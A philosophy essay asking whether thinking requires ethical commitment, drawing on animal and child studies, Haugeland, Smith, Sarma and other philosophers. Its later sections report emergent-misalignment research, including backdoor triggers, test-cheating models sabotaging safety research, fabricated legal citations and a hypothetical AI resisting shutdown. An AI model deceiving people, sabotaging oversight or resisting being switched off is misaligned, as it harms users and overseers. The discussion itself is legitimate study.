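The most famous evidence that animals care about fairness comes from *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), in which Brosnan and de Waal had five female capuchin monkeys trade tokens for food. A monkey was usually content with a slice of cucumber. But when her neighbour got a grape for the same token, she was more likely to refuse the cucumber or stop trading, and some monkeys threw the cucumber at the experimenter.

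The monkey may have been protesting because her neighbour got a better reward, or she may just have lost interest in cucumber after seeing a grape. To tell these apart, researchers show the monkey the grape without giving it to anyone, or put it in an empty cage. If she minds the inequality, she should refuse the cucumber more often when a neighbour gets the grape than when no one does.

*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the original data from 23 studies of this kind, covering 302 animals from 18 species and 60,430 observations. When better food was visible, the odds that an animal would refuse its own food rose by about two thirds. Whether a partner got the better food made almost no further difference.

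That is strong evidence that disappointment explains most of the refusals, but it doesn't quite prove that no capuchin minds getting less than another. The researchers had data on only 43 capuchins, and their estimate for capuchins is compatible with unequal treatment either more than doubling the odds of a refusal or slightly reducing them. They also couldn't include experiments in which animals choose between fair and unfair experimenters.

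But even a firm result would have supported less than the headlines suggested. A monkey who objects to getting less than her neighbour is defending her own share. To show a commitment to equal rewards, she would have to be bothered when she got the grape and her neighbour got the cucumber.

### Correcting a puppet

Young children hold others to rules when they have nothing to gain. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested this in a 2008 paper that shares its main title, *The Sources of Normativity*, with Korsgaard's lectures. An experimenter taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. Then a puppet asked to join in and made a move that broke the rules. In a control condition, the puppet did the same thing in a setting where it wasn't a mistake.

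Both age groups objected to the puppet, or tried to teach it, more often when its move was a mistake. The three-year-olds were more explicit and would tell the puppet how the game went. Since the puppet made the same movement in both conditions, the children can't have been reacting to the movement alone. They treated it as wrong because of the game, much as Reiland's chess players do when someone castles with two hands.

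This is far better evidence of norm-holding than the chimpanzee videos provide, because the children tried to correct the puppet rather than just staring at it. But it shows only that they hold someone else to a norm, whereas commitment means holding oneself to one. A child might correct the puppet and still cheat whenever she liked. She has at least grasped that an action can be wrong even if it doesn't hurt or disadvantage her, which is most of what commitment requires.

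The rules the children enforced were arbitrary, so the experiment is about norms in general, not ethics. Children don't seem to grasp moral norms much later, though, since three-year-olds already distinguish moral wrongs from conventional ones.

### Reasoning before rules, or the beginnings of both

If animals and infants reason well without holding themselves or anyone else to a norm, then reasoning doesn't require ethics. But they may have rough versions of both reasoning and ethics, which develop together. The evidence doesn't yet settle which is right.

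Chimpanzees look more like reasoners without norms. We have good evidence that they weigh clues, but much weaker evidence that they hold one another to any rule. Two-year-olds look almost like the reverse, since they correct a puppet's mistakes in a game but couldn't tell a reliable informant from a useless one. If both findings held up, either ability could develop ahead of the other. But we can't compare the two groups directly, because the chimpanzees only had to notice a stone, while the children had to keep track of two people over many trials.

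A defender of the claim can say that the chimpanzees don't count against it. They respond to evidence and to other chimpanzees' reactions, but we don't know whether they regard their own lapses in either case as mistakes. If they don't, they have only the beginnings of logic and ethics. This reading is reasonable and close to Korsgaard's, but it answers an objection without establishing the claim, because a creature that lacks fully developed logic and ethics doesn't show that nothing could have one without the other.

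Babies are harder for the defender to explain. A five-month-old who sees a second toy added to one behind a screen expects two toys there, more than a year before she corrects a puppet's mistakes. If her expectation counts as thinking, then as far as anyone can tell, we all think before we are committed to any norm. The defender could say that it counts only because of what she will grow into, but she would have the same expectation even if she were never going to learn to talk.

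It would help to know what chimpanzees do when their choice doesn't affect whether they get food. Suppose a chimpanzee picks the rattling box. The experimenter gives it a piece of apple regardless of what was inside, then shows it the stone from the box and leaves both boxes within reach. A chimpanzee that wants only apple has no reason to look again. One that went back and opened the other box might just be curious or hoping for more, so the experimenters would need a control in which the first choice had been right. But if chimpanzees went back mainly when they had been wrong, that would begin to suggest that being wrong mattered to them. If these chimpanzees had also never objected to what Frank did to Irene's infant, they would be the best evidence yet that a creature can hold itself to the truth without holding anyone to a moral rule.

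## Machines

Davidson denied that dogs have beliefs because dogs can't talk. Machines now talk fluently, and some reason extremely well. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved the International Mathematical Olympiad's hardest problem, which only five contestants fully solved. It wrote its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI systems have since solved problems that had been open for decades, with proofs checked by computer.

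So if such a system has no mind, bad logic can't be the reason. A proof of this kind shows that logical norms apply to the system's output and that the output meets them. If the system tries another step whenever a checker rejects one, norms also guide it, much as they guided Betty the crow. But we can't tell from the proof whether the system would have seen a gap in it as its own mistake. Several philosophers who tie mind to commitment have argued that it wouldn't.

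### Giving a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland said that the trouble with computers is that they don't give a damn. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, describes one of his arguments, which is about translating an anecdote into German. The translator has to see what is embarrassing about the anecdote, and Haugeland thought this required a sense of self that embarrassment could diminish.

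As a claim about translation, this hasn't lasted. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggested that a system could turn "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" into "Where are the snows of yesteryear?", and avoid the clumsy "snows of previous years", without feeling any nostalgia. Language models now do this sort of thing routinely. They also cope with "The box was in the pen", an old example that Haugeland discusses in a 2006 interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. (A box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen. Early programs could store any number of facts about pens, but couldn't work out that size was the one that mattered.)

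In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) nevertheless applies Haugeland's view to language models, and argues that caring and taking responsibility are what make understanding possible. That claim could be true no matter how well the models translate, but it needs an argument that doesn't rely on their failures. Haugeland gave one in the interview and in his book *Having Thought*, and it goes roughly like this.

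1. A thought is about something only if it can be wrong, and whether it is wrong depends on the thing itself.
2. No observation can show itself to be wrong. Only a conflict with other observations can do that.
3. Observations conflict only in light of standards that say what is possible.
4. A standard exposes mistakes only if the thinker is committed to it.
5. She must be able to fail in this commitment. If honest effort doesn't remove the conflicts, she has to face giving up her whole way of understanding the subject.
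6. Computers have no such commitment, so their states are about things only because we use them that way.

Suppose you see a deer across a field, walk closer, and find a cow. The two observations conflict only if you assume that deer don't turn into cows. If you shrugged and decided that this deer had, you would never discover your mistake. Haugeland's main example was science. He thought someone who didn't care whether theory and experiment agreed couldn't be a scientist.

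*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland lets standards correct observations but never lets the standards themselves be mistaken. Suppose we discovered that all cats had always been robots. On Haugeland's view, we would have to conclude that there were no cats. It seems more natural to say that there are cats and that we were wrong to think they were animals. This is a good objection, but Haugeland could accept it and say that the thinker is committed to getting cats right, not to any particular belief about them.

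A more serious problem is that holding to a standard doesn't obviously require caring. A program that labels animals in a video could contain the rule that deer don't turn into cows. If it labels an animal a deer and later labels it a cow, it changes the first label. It never drops the rule, because the programmer gave it no way to. Haugeland would answer that the standard is the programmer's. People can refuse to follow a rule, he says, but a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. He considers the reply that a person who refuses out of conscience is just running a higher-priority program, and calls it "absurd, and even vile". Even if it is both, that isn't an argument against it. Language models refuse requests every day, and anyone who discounts these refusals because training produced them has to explain why our own refusals count when upbringing produced them.

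Saying that caring is a feeling doesn't help either. Railton thinks that agents could live by norms together without feelings like ours if they could regulate themselves, represent one another's goals and make commitments. A 2023 essay in Epoché Magazine draws on Haugeland to argue that we might eventually make computers give a damn. So step 6 looks like a claim about particular machines, and somebody would have to check it.

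Even if the whole argument works, it requires only a commitment to getting things right. Bennett Helm thinks Haugeland's account also needed to include other people. Pedersen explains in *Giving a Damn* that Helm worries a chess player could escape any criticism by announcing that he was playing by different rules, so Helm concludes that thinkers must hold one another responsible for their beliefs. But scientists can hold one another responsible for their chemistry without asking what the chemistry is for. Fritz Haber cared a great deal about getting his chemistry right, and in 1915 he supervised the release of chlorine gas at Ypres. He had moral commitments, including patriotic ones, but they weren't what made his chemistry about chlorine.

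### The wrong memory stick

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith includes ethics in his account of what machines lack. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, he calls the calculation that computers excel at "reckoning". He contrasts it with "judgment", deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and says that nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to judgment.

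*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes an example from Smith's book. You tell a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for his own, and the computer copies the file to that one. Smith thinks the computer has no way to distinguish the particular stick you meant from whatever happens to be in the slot. A system with judgment would know the difference between the world and its own description of it, and would defer to the world when they disagreed.

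That seems a fair description of the computer in the example. But a programmer could have the computer record the stick's serial number, check it after copying, and report that the file had gone to the wrong place. This might not be everything Smith means by deferring to the world, but it deals with the trickster using memory rather than ethics.

Smith also uses "judgment" in its everyday sense, for what we find missing in people who ignore consequences or fail to uphold justice and humanity. Keer struggles to say how this relates to his more technical idea, and I think the difficulty lies in Smith's account. Someone can be careful about which stick is in the slot without caring whose it is. The trickster in the story has to keep the two sticks apart in order to cheat you.

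### Dolores and the plug

Lo Presti (2020), in *Ethical Consequences of Autonomous AI*, argues that the fear of autonomous machines turning against us comes from a mistaken picture of human intelligence. His example is Dolores, an android in the television series *Westworld*, who rejects the role her makers gave her and plans a revolt. On what he calls the empiricist picture, intelligence consists of sorting stimuli and choosing effective behaviour. Dolores can do both, so we seem to have no principled reason to rank our goals above hers.

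Lo Presti prefers a picture that he takes from Sellars and Brandom, on which thinking requires membership of a community whose members hold one another to standards. Dolores could plan better than any human being and still not be a thinker in this sense. Machines could become thinkers, he says, but only by forming a community themselves. We can't do it for them, any more than we can make a cat a person by treating it as one. (This seems too quick. Adults treat babies as members of a community long before they can take part in it, and that is partly how babies come to take part.)

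Lo Presti thinks that if machines did form such a community, we could at least reason with them when our standards conflicted. If they only pursued fixed goals, we should "pull the plug".

This isn't very reassuring. Lo Presti's own definition of the threat includes physical harm, and a machine doesn't have to be a thinker in Brandom's sense to cause it. The orthogonality thesis is about machines of this sort, and one that plans well may plan to prevent people from switching it off. Lo Presti also admits that human communities with different standards have often treated one another badly when they met. His argument is stronger against another worry, that machines with our planning abilities would have our standing because of them. But he offers no argument against the empiricist picture, so that picture is mistaken only if Sellars and Brandom are right.

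### Whether a maximiser can obey a norm

Haugeland and Smith think that computers lack commitment. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, tries to prove that many computers cannot have it, including language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns from the rankings to give each answer a single score, and further training adjusts the first model to produce higher-scoring answers. Sarma's argument has five steps.

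1. Norms govern a system only if it treats some boundaries as ones it may not trade for any gain.
2. The system must also be able to stop at such a boundary because going on is impermissible, and not because stopping scores better.
3. Training on a single score puts every value on one scale, so enough of one value can always make up for losing another.
4. A system that always chooses the highest-scoring output never stops in the required sense. It just moves to the next best option.
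5. So norms can't govern a system whose every step maximises one quantity.

To illustrate step 3, Sarma imagines that accuracy adds 100 points to an answer's score. The system will then give up accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma uses this trade-off to explain why models flatter people, and step 4 to explain why they invent facts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked it whether the cases were real, and it had answered yes.

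The argument depends on whether a trained model maximises anything when it runs. The score shaped the model during training, but the model doesn't normally use it to answer questions. Instead, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word (or piece of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Sarma mentions this random choice, but says elsewhere that the system always outputs the highest-scoring sequence.

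Even a model that always took the most likely next word might not produce the most likely sequence. Suppose the first word has a 60 per cent probability of being "Yes" and a 40 per cent probability of being "No". The most likely continuation has a probability of 50 per cent after "Yes" and 90 per cent after "No". The model would start with "Yes" and produce a sequence with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent, even though a sequence starting with "No" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 per cent.

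Sarma could reply that it is enough for maximisation to have shaped the model. But natural selection shaped human brains, and Sarma thinks norms can govern people. Sarma explains this by saying that selection favoured fitness but produced mechanisms with a logic of their own, such as those in the prefrontal cortex that let us override an urge. This is a good answer, and it works for language models too. Training favoured high scores, but it may have produced mechanisms that do something other than pursue them. Sarma also considers the theory that brains constantly minimise a quantity called free energy, and replies that a theory that can redescribe any behaviour can't settle what governs it. We could say the same about describing a language model as a maximiser.

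Step 3 has its own problem, because a system could rank every honest answer above every dishonest one and consider how pleasing an answer is only when choosing between honest ones. A dictionary orders words in the same way, putting "azure" before "baby" because of the first letter, whatever letters follow. Sarma claims that rankings like this have a hidden point at which the first value becomes tradeable, but this one has no such point. Training on a single score could in principle produce a system that behaves this way, though it may rarely do so in practice.

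Sarma argues that ChatGPT lacks the capacity because users can talk models out of their refusals with clever prompts. This suggests that many of the models' boundaries give way under pressure. But people can talk one another out of their principles too, and Sarma treats that as a failure to use a capacity they still have. The lawyers in the *Mata* case also failed to stop when they should have. If the invented citations show that ChatGPT lacks the capacity, we need to know why filing them doesn't show the same about the lawyers.

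Finally, Sarma says that the two conditions follow from the limits of any physical system and are not stipulated. Such a system will sometimes malfunction, so it needs a monitor. A monitor that reasons would rely on the capacity it was checking, so it would need a monitor of its own, and so on. The monitor must therefore work without reasoning, as pain does when it makes you pull your hand off a stove. But monitors that don't reason can also fail, as smoke detectors sometimes do, so this doesn't obviously end the regress.

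The argument about monitors also doesn't establish the first condition, that some boundaries must never be traded off. Someone who breaks a lunch date to drive a neighbour to hospital puts one obligation above another, but she was committed to both. Limits on energy or computing power don't explain why a creature that always weighed its obligations this way would have no obligations. So at least one of Sarma's conditions looks stipulated. Sarma also holds that outsiders can establish that the right kind of alarm is absent, but never that it is present. No machine could then show that it had passed, which invites the method form of the exclusion objection.

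### Training on insecure code

Some experiments seem to show that norms of different kinds are connected inside language models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. When they asked the model eight questions they had selected on other subjects, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful to people. For example, it said that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, about 6 per cent of the retrained model's answers were misaligned.

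Models trained on secure code showed no such change, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching a computer security class. In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a certain trigger, and the model gave misaligned answers to other questions mainly when the trigger was present.

Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced a stronger effect by training models on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned, while 99 per cent were coherent. Researchers at OpenAI found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model that had learnt to cheat on coding tests also tried to sabotage safety research in 12 per cent of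 trials. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

These researchers were studying AI safety and didn't set out to test whether ethics is part of thinking. Their work at first seems to support that claim. Railton had suggested that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethical considerations might have a common root, so that removing a highly intelligent system's ethical sensitivity would damage its sensitivity to evidence. He pointed out that psychopaths often have trouble with attention and planning. He also thought that although a clever cheat can exploit a community that shares knowledge, building such a community takes people who cooperate.

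However, the experiments are weak evidence of a link between ethics and logic. Giving someone code with a hidden flaw already wrongs them, and training a model on the same kind of code did no damage when the user wanted it. So bad faith towards a user seems to have spread into other bad conduct. To test for a link with logic, researchers would need to train a model on mistakes that hurt nobody, such as invalid proofs about triangles, and see whether it became cruel. Turner and Soligo's figures also count somewhat against Railton's suggestion, because their models could give many harmful answers and remain coherent. Coherence is an easy test, though, and the models may have become worse at harder kinds of reasoning.

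Even a strong causal link would not make ethics part of what reasoning is. Lack of sleep makes people worse at arithmetic and less patient with their children, but patience isn't part of arithmetic. The link in these models probably reflects how they learnt from human writing, in which characters who do one malicious thing tend to do others. Engineers can weaken it with a few hundred examples or a one-sentence instruction, whereas nobody could separate chess from its rules that way. A defender of the claim might consistently reply that GPT-4o never had a mind, but then its behaviour can't be evidence for or against the claim.

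### Trained to conform, or committed

The fact that other people put norms into a trained machine doesn't show that it can only conform to them. Wolfendale's complaint that designers choose AI systems' goals is close to the opposite view. The woman who crossed out 44 probably learnt to carry the one from a teacher who marked her sums, but she counts as committed because of what she does now that nobody is marking them.

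We could look for something similar in a machine. Suppose an AI system submits a proof and gets full marks because the proof checker has a bug. A week later, while working on another problem, it finds a gap in the proof. Nobody else has noticed, and it would lose the marks if it reported the gap. If it had only learnt to satisfy the checker, it would have no reason to go back. If it withdrew the proof and tried to repair it because it had set out to prove the theorem and hadn't, that would look much more like treating the gap as its own mistake.

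One confession wouldn't be enough, since the system's training might have rewarded confessing. Researchers would need to find the same behaviour where confessing had never been rewarded, in subjects the training didn't cover, and when the system had no sign that anyone was watching. The evidence would be stronger if the system also used the standard it had learnt to criticise its training, for instance by objecting that the marking scheme rewarded bad proofs. Railton thinks capable artificial agents would be more dangerous if they couldn't question their goals. An agent that objected for good reasons would also seem to distinguish what it ought to do from what it has been told to do, which Haugeland said no computer could do.

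A sceptic could still call all this a very general habit that training produced. But we could describe the woman's corrections the same way, so the sceptic would have to say what she has that the machine lacks. If the answer is feeling, the machine might be committed to a norm without being sentient.

Passing these tests with proofs wouldn't show that the machine had any moral commitments. Suppose it had also lied to a colleague about checking the proof, so that she would stop asking questions. It might withdraw the proof as soon as it found the gap, but see no need to put the lie right. If it treated everyone it dealt with this way, it would be very close to the being in Kant's footnote, who reasons extremely well but never suspects that there is a moral law.
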